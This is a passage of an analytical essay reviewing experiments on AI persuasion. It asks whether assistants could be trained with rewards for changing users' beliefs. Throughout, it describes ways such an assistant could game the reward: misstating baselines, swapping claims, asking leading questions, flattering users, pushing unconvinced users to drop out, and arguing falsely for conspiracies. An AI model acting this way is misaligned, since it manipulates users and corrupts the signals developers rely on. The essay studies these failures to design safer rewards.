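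The small stealth effect is therefore not evidence that people in the open argument were only being polite. They may still have been, as is possible whenever people give ratings straight after an openly persuasive conversation. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that would have helped settle this, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

Conversations with an assistant rewarded for belief revision would resemble the open argument more than the hints, because they would be about the user's opinion. But if users mostly wanted help with other things, the assistant would probably also have few chances to raise their opinions.

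### A test on social media

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that gives better evidence of whether changes last. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it had instructions to give both sides. In a survey that week, the two groups' answers to five fixed statements differed by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and nine weeks after the test it was about 0.03 and no longer significant.

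Politeness probably doesn't explain the difference at three weeks, because both groups had discussed the same topic with the same assistant, and the secret instructions were gone by then. A real but temporary change fits the results better.

One of the five statements was that children under 16 should be banned from using social media. Arguments for social media reduced agreement that heavy use harms young people, and that scientists consider it harmful, by nearly 0.2 standard deviations each. Agreement with the ban fell by only 0.045 standard deviations, which was not significant. The assistant had no significant effect on views about the ban at any point in the following nine weeks.

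Our user could really have changed their mind about the evidence without changing it about the policy. A judge that took "maybe the harm is exaggerated" as weaker support for the ban would record the wrong change. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on views of the ban, but asking about each claim separately shows where most of the movement was.

### Does a change in attitude lead to action?

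*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports the closest test of whether stated changes carry over into action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates, and they could give up at any point. Conversations about the petition raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with conversations about a neutral topic.

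The study compared effects on attitudes and on signing across experimental conditions, and found almost no correlation between them. In one experiment, with 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the combinations that most increased support for the petition weren't the ones that most increased signing (r = 0.05). The other experiment compared eight persuasion strategies (r = 0.18), which is too few to rule out a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study doesn't report whether the individuals whose attitudes changed were the ones who signed.

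There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of persuasion work differently. Informing people about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. This pattern can occur even when people report their attitudes sincerely. Someone who goes from opposing a petition to being unsure about it has changed their mind but still has no reason to sign, whereas a supporter may only need encouragement.

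A signature is therefore poor evidence of a revised belief. All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, though some had no significant effect on attitudes. One strategy, called commitment escalation, raised signing by 20.6 points. It led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to explicit pledges, much as a series of leading questions might. People signed straight after the conversation, so some may have signed because they had just said they would.

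### When the assistant does the moving

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured opinion change in both the person and the AI. In the study, 266 Americans each considered one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers on their children. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which initially took the opposite side. Others read a fixed statement of the opposite view and could search the web. Everyone rated their opinion on the question before and after.

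On a five-point scale, the average change was 0.87 points for people who debated a standard chatbot, 0.93 for those who debated one that knew about their background, and 0.75 for readers. Neither debate group differed significantly from the readers. GPT-4o's own position moved by 1.2 points in the standard debates and 1.5 in the personalised ones, generally towards the user's.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, but the study can't quite show this. The readers also saw an argument against their view, so the comparison measures what debating adds to reading, not the total effect of the debate. The averages ignore direction, so they count ordinary variation in people's answers as change. The groups were small enough that debating a standard chatbot could have added nearly half a point without the study detecting it.

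The model's movement is much clearer. When a conversation starts with disagreement and ends with agreement, a judge could conclude that the assistant persuaded the person, even if the assistant was the one that changed its position. In the standard debates, the model's movement was the main reason the gap narrowed in 44 of 84 conversations, and the person's movement was the main reason in 22. People noticed some of this narrowing but underestimated it. Rewarding an assistant for reaching agreement would therefore also reward it for changing its own position.

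### Comparison with deliberative polls

Asking a fixed question before and after a conversation can show that opinions changed, but not whether they changed for good reasons. To address this, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compare opinion changes after AI conversations with those after deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens rates policy proposals, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then rates the proposals again. If people who talk to an AI move in the same direction as the poll participants, that is some reassurance about the AI's influence.

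The experiment used 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. Researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models about either one group of proposals or travel. Average changes in opinion after the policy discussions tended to go in the same direction as in the polls, while changes after the travel discussions showed no such pattern.

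About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings before and after the conversation differed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on American political issues and 1.30 on chatbot policy. Like Jiang and colleagues' figures, these two averages ignore the direction of change, so the comparison with the travel group is better evidence that some of the change was real.

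The AI conversations only partly matched the polls. On American political issues, the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that sycophancy may be the reason. People may also soften when they meet their opponents, which a chat with a machine can't reproduce.

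Kroner Dale and colleagues also point out that an AI could use bad arguments to move people in the same direction as a poll. A leading question that happened to favour the informed answer would do well in this comparison. They therefore recommend using the comparison alongside other tests, including whether a model represents different views fairly.

### Which changes could be politeness?

All these studies kept the wording fixed and collected ratings outside the dialogue. They differ more in the delay before the ratings and in how easily people could guess which answer the chatbot was promoting.

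| Study | Fixed wording | Delay | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, stealth | Three statements on basic income | Up to eight weeks | Online survey | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | The same three statements | Minutes | The survey containing the chat | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Five statements on social media | Same week, then three and nine weeks | Online surveys | 0.168, then 0.101, then about 0.03 standard deviations |
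| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Support for one petition, and signing it | Minutes | Study form and petition website | Signing up 12.8 and 19.7 points |
| Jiang and colleagues | One of 50 debate questions | Minutes | A page on the chat website | No significant difference from reading |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Proposals from earlier polls | Minutes | Study questionnaire | Average changes in the same direction as the polls |
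| Frantzi and colleagues | One question on feminism | Minutes | Study questionnaire | 0.96 or 0.38 points out of 10 towards the assigned side |

None of the designs completely rules out demand effects. The social-media test comes closest, because the persuasion was hidden and part of the effect lasted three weeks. The stealth experiment is also fairly well protected, though it found little change. In the studies that measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation, people could still have been answering to please the researchers, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. Hewitt and colleagues gave their models no side to argue, which makes it harder for participants to guess the wanted answer.

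Other evidence suggests that politeness isn't the main cause of the immediate effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. If people were changing their answers to please the chatbot, the disclosure should have made it more persuasive. However, some may have resisted because they didn't want to look gullible, which would also distort their answers.

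In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, reduced its effect by 4.2 points and eliminated its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The AI's aim was just as obvious in short messages, so at least some of its usual effect seems to depend on how much it tells people. The lasting effects of Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations also fit this explanation.

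### Concessions and later ratings

For a belief-revision reward, the most useful comparison would be between what each user conceded in the conversation and how their rating changed outside it. None of these experiments on people reports that comparison. Jiang and colleagues came closest by having GPT-4.1 label whether each new message showed a change in the person's position. People seemed to shift fairly often at first and less often later, and their final ratings changed no more than those of people who had only read a statement. But Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the people who seemed to shift were the ones whose ratings changed.

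One of its examples shows how such a label could be wrong. In a debate about whether websites should use ID checks to verify ages, the model suggested that an outside organisation could run the checks, and asked what criteria the person would consider essential in choosing one. The person replied that a well-vetted organisation would ease concerns, and that it should be non-profit and non-partisan. The label was "change to agree more with the motion". The person may really have softened, or may only have been saying who should run the checks without wanting them.

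*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) made a more direct comparison using language models. It ran 480 debates between pairs of models about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. One model had no assigned position, and in each reply it had to accept, reject or ignore the other's argument. After every round, it rated the original claim from 0 to 6 in response to a separate prompt.

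The unassigned model accepted 90% of the arguments, but its rating moved by an average of only 0.41 points towards natural causes over 20 rounds. Siahkamari and colleagues also kept a running score that moved one point towards the opponent's position after each acceptance and one point away after each rejection. This score matched the separate rating only a third of the time and was off by an average of 1.5 points. A model can accept an argument without giving up its position, and in a third of the debates the opponent was arguing for human causes anyway. But a judge that treated each "accept" as a step towards the opponent would badly misjudge how far these models had moved, which matters if developers use similar ones as simulated users.

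Frantzi and colleagues had another model search the transcripts for leading questions, changes of subject and other tactics. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it asked leading questions in more conversations than when it argued the opposite, and it avoided the user's point by changing the subject in 55% of conversations, compared with at most 27% in the other groups. Yet it persuaded people less. The tactics may not be the reason, because the researchers didn't assign them at random and the model may have used them because it had weaker arguments.

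In nearly all the conversations, the model also flattered the user or avoided seriously challenging them. Users treated this way rated the model as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other users' did. Judging assistants by how persuasive users find them would therefore tend to reward flattery.

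## Can a reward be made to resist these moves?

The easiest way to fix a belief-revision reward is to have a second model review the transcript before the assistant gets any credit. This model would check whether the user's concession bears on the original claim, whether it followed a leading question, and whether the user confirmed the assistant's restatements.

### Checking the under-16s conversation

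Comparing the claims is mostly a matter of logic. Accepting a new claim counts against the original only if the two can't both be true, and rejecting a new claim counts against the original only if the original entails it. In the conversation that scored −0.55, the user's credence in a ban stayed at 0.80 throughout, but the log recorded a fall from 0.95 to 0.40. A checker could work through this case as follows.

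| Line in the log | What the checker finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "So you're certain that a ban is the answer." | The user only said they thought so, and never confirmed "certain" | Discards the 0.95 |
| "Then would you really ban every under-16, with no exceptions?" | Thinking a ban is right doesn't entail wanting one without exceptions | Discards the 40% as an answer about the ban |
| The same question | "Really" shows which answer the assistant expects | Flags the question as leading |

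The checker now has no baseline and no final answer about the original claim, so it correctly awards nothing. It catches the changed claim and the misstated baseline, but it can do little about insincere answers. If the assistant had asked, "How sure are you now that a ban is right?" and the user had said 60% out of politeness, that answer would have passed all three checks.

The checker can also withhold credit that the assistant deserves. If the hard cases had really lowered the user's credence in a ban from 0.80 to 0.60, the assistant would still earn nothing for the same log. Requiring users to confirm restatements gives less protection than it seems to, because people readily confirm bad ones. It is safer to accept only figures that users supply themselves.

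The checker has to catch a larger share of weakened restatements when honest argument works less often. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that honest argument earns credit in 20% of conversations and a weakened restatement in 60%. If the checker catches a share c of the restatements, their average score falls to 0.60(1 − c), which is below 0.20 only if c is more than two-thirds. On a hard topic where honest argument works 2% of the time, the checker would have to catch about 97%.

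Deducting one point for every restatement caught lets the checker deter restatements with a lower catch rate. If the checker catches a share c of them, restating averages 0.60 − 1.60c, which drops below honest argument's 0.02 on the hard topic once c reaches about 36%. But if the checker also penalizes 10% of honest conversations, honest argument on that topic averages 0.90 × 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08, and the assistant would do better never to challenge anyone.

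Some evidence suggests that penalties help. In simulated trials, Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining penalties for bad tactics with guidance on acceptable ones and a little training on clean examples. Improving the prosecutors' ability to recognise fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. However, the judge in these trials could check each statement against a fixed list of evidence, and no such list exists for a user's beliefs. Baldo and colleagues also found that common bad habits can survive at low rates under evolving penalties.

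### Can models tell when a view has changed?

Han, Du and colleagues (2026) report a good result in *Ψ-Bench*, a test of how well models persuade simulated people. They had a model score real r/ChangeMyView discussions for persuasive effect, then compared its scores with the deltas that users award when a reply changes their view. The model achieved 96 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 means every successful discussion outranks every unsuccessful one.

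Han and colleagues then removed the poster's last message and had a model playing the poster write a new one. The judge's score fell to 66.9, or 60.5 if the simulated poster had no description of the real poster's personality. Part of this drop comes from the simulator, since a wrong last message would mislead even a perfect judge. But the drop also suggests that the earlier score of 96 depended heavily on the poster's real last message. Models seem to be good at recognising a written concession, but an assistant can obtain one by a trick.

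Models do much worse when they have only the argument. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, half the replies had won a delta, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The eight models playing the poster were wrong 41% to 46% of the time.

The models' errors also depended on the role they were given. When they judged as outside observers rather than as the poster, all eight missed more successful replies and accepted fewer unsuccessful ones. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, wrongly accepted replies fell from 37.6% of all judgements to 8.6%, and wrongly rejected ones rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. Neither role is clearly better for a reward, because a judge playing the user would credit unpersuasive arguments, while an observer would overlook many persuasive ones.

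Smaller changes to the instructions may matter less. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a model judged the stance in 299 conversations under two versions of a prompt and gave the same verdict 92% of the time. Different judge models agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time. Such agreement is useful, but several judges can all make the same mistake of treating a polite "yes" as sincere.

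Deltas are a doubtful guide to what people believe, so a better test is whether models can predict ratings that people give outside the chat. In March 2026, *The Hidden Puppet Master* reported such a test with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation.

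The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and predictions missed by 14 to 17 points on average. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would have given a root-mean-square error of the same size. The best model, GPT-4o, reduced this error to 20 points, which cuts the squared error by less than a fifth, and Llama-3.1-70B hardly improved on guessing the average.

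Some of this modest success may only reflect regression to the mean, since the models were given the first rating. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8 and have equal variance, a prediction based on the first rating alone would correlate with the change at √((1 − 0.8)/2), or about 0.32.

The models also erred in both directions. The average change was 3.3 points, but GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini-2.0-Flash predicted 5.5, and Llama-3.1-70B predicted 6.1. According to the study's summary, however, models underestimate how far people move.

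*The Hidden Puppet Master* also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Only one of their scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's stated beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Flagging leading questions may still be worthwhile, since a developer can object to a tactic whether or not it works. But checking a transcript for manipulation doesn't show whether the person's belief changed.

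### Paying for ratings instead of concessions

A developer could stop basing the reward on what the user says in the chat. Instead, a random sample of users would rate a fixed claim before the conversation and again some weeks later, following the protocol for outside measurement. The developer would then train a model to predict the measured change from the transcript, and use its predictions to score conversations with all other users.

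This removes the assistant's control over both the claim and the baseline, at least in the sampled conversations, and it reduces insincere expression. The predictor is the weak point. People who have changed their minds presumably concede more often than people who haven't, so the predictor will learn to treat "you're right" as evidence of a changed mind, and the assistant can then still be rewarded for concessions. Hiding the user's replies from the predictor would prevent this but make it less accurate. The developer would also need to keep auditing new conversations, because an assistant trained against a predictor will tend to find its mistakes.

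Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built something close to this for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 participations, British adults rated political statements before and after talking to a model. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict belief change. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one.

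Using the predictor to choose among drafts added 2.3 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open models, but only about 0.6 for commercial models. This selection didn't change the persuading model, so reinforcement learning against the same predictor could produce larger gains and more exploitation. The predictor was also trained on ratings people gave right after the conversation, so its scores may partly reflect what makes people answer politely.

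Audits are noisy, and so they are expensive. Suppose two versions of an assistant differ by 2 points in their real effect, and second ratings vary by about 15 points among people with the same first rating. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each version needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 880

audited users. At an assumed £2 per completed follow-up, that single comparison costs about £3,500. Waiting a month for the second rating creates another problem, because by then training may have changed the assistant whose conversations the users are being asked about.

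People who skip the survey can also distort the reward. Suppose half of the users move by 20 points and half don't move, for an average of 10. If half of the unmoved users skip the survey, the average among the rest rises to 13.3. An assistant could therefore raise its reward by boring or offending the people it had failed to convince. Hackenburg and colleagues lost up to 3.5% of participants after assigning them to a conversation, with some signs that losses differed between conditions. Their main findings held when they assumed that the missing people hadn't changed their minds. A reward could also count missing people as unmoved, which in this example brings the average back to 10.

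Consent is harder to fix. The British participants had agreed to take part in a study and received an explanation afterwards, whereas someone asking for help with a letter has neither agreed to a study nor been given an explanation. The Reddit users were angry when they discovered that researchers had been testing AI persuasion on them, even though they had come to the forum to have their views challenged. A developer could ask for volunteers, but people who volunteer to have their opinions tested may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. The ratings would also be a record of users' political views.

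Simulated users avoid the problem of consent. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* copies the conversation after each turn, asks the simulated listener three yes/no questions in the copy, and then deletes it. The persuader never sees the answers, so the listener has no reason to be polite. The method subtracts the listener's probability of "no" from its probability of "yes" and averages the result over the three questions. The reward is the change in that average, combined with a reward for the final outcome. With this reward, the rate of full acceptance of the persuader's proposals rose to 52.5%, compared with 35.8% for the best version without it.

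These questions are still flawed when asked privately. One asks whether the persuader is persuasive, and another asks whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. Neither measures confidence in a fixed claim, and the second invites the same errors as asking people whether they have changed their minds. No question asks whether the listener feels pressured. Simulated listeners may also be poor substitutes for people. Moore and colleagues gave ordinary simulated users 64 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference. Their own simulator, which explicitly tracks its beliefs, scored 81, so better substitutes may be possible.

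### Rewards that don't favour change

A more radical fix is to stop rewarding changes in belief. The developer could instead reward the assistant when a user has encountered the best objection to their view and given a considered reply, whatever they conclude.

Suppose the user hears about the teenager with a rare illness and answers that a sensible law would exempt patient groups, but still gives the ban 0.80. A belief-revision reward would be zero for this conversation, even though it may have been a very good one. The alternative reward would give the assistant full credit, and would give the same credit if the user had dropped to 0.40 and explained why. Because the recorded shift no longer affects the reward, the assistant gains nothing by swapping the claim, misstating the baseline or collecting an insincere "yes".

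This reward could also make honest argument easier to learn on hard topics, because an assistant can succeed even if nobody moves.

The reward has to be the same whether users keep or change their views. Rewarding the assistant only when users keep their views would encourage flattery, or objections too weak to trouble anyone. A developer could take the objections from people who oppose the ban. The assistant might also write users' replies for them, so the developer could have users write their replies on a separate form. But a grader who dislikes the ban may rate replies from users who stopped supporting it as more thoughtful. The developer could test for this by giving the grader pairs of equally good replies that reach opposite conclusions.

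Nobody seems to have trained an assistant for real users in this way. The practical objection is that it means testing users during a conversation, and few people will want to write a paragraph on the best case against their opinion before getting their letter back.

### When the change is real but the argument is bad

Even if the score were exactly c₁(p) − c₀(p), the real change in the user's credence, the assistant would get the same reward for a false argument as for a sound one that moved the user equally far. Better measurement can't fix this, which makes it the most serious objection to rewarding belief revision.

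In Wei and colleagues' simulated trials, the reward gave no clear advantage to honest tactics. They looked for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 trials and controlled for the case, the model and the instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change belief and giving false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so the reward didn't specifically favour dishonesty.

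Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with real people. Using the predictor to choose replies made the open models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
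| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Making more claims seems to matter more for persuasion than making false ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims, and a developer might be able to reduce it without losing much persuasiveness.

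*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested the objection more directly. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. With the safeguards in place, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size in either condition. The experiments randomly assigned people to hear one side, so regression to the mean can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

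A reward for belief change in either direction would have been about the same whether the model argued for a theory or against it. After the experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. An assistant trained this way could get one reward for creating the false belief and a larger one for removing it.

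A reward could require accuracy as well as a change in belief. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.8 when arguing in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, sometimes because it began by presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

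The remaining 4.8 points show the limit of this rule. Fact-checking gave the promoting model's claims an average accuracy score of 90 out of 100, and the opposing model's 91. A model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side so that they suggest a third, and checking claims one at a time won't catch this.

A stronger reply is to reward the assistant for moving the user's rating towards what the evidence supports. For a forecast, the payment rule that encourages candid ratings can also set the assistant's reward, at 1 − d², where d is again the gap between the user's rating and the outcome. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance that most Australian 14-year-olds will still be using social media in 2028.

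| User's final credence | Assistant's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 |

The assistant gets the most reward by bringing the user to 0.80, and gets less if it pushes further. If the user is already at 0.80, it does best to leave them alone. The rule doesn't use a baseline, so misstating one can't raise the reward. The rating still has to be candid, and the developer has to wait until 2028 or rely on someone's judgement of what the evidence supports.

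This rule can't score views on the ban itself, which no event will settle. Two people could agree about how well age checks work and how much harm the apps do, and still disagree about the ban because one cares more about protecting children and the other about their freedom.

Deliberative polls offer a possible standard for such questions, but Hewitt and colleagues say developers shouldn't use their comparison with these polls as a training target. A model could shift people's views in the same direction as the poll did but by quite different means, or shift them the other way by telling people something important that the poll's briefing left out. The polls also go out of date, and those in the comparison surveyed only Americans.

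The developer could instead reward accuracy on the factual questions and give no reward for changes in users' views on the ban itself. That seems the most defensible option, and it fits the finding by Velez and colleagues that people's views about the harms of social media can change while their views on a ban barely do. Even so, an assistant could teach a user five true facts that count against a ban and none that count in favour. Each of the user's factual ratings would become more accurate, and their support for the ban would probably fall. Testing users on a balanced list of facts would help, but supporters and opponents of a ban would choose different facts for the list.
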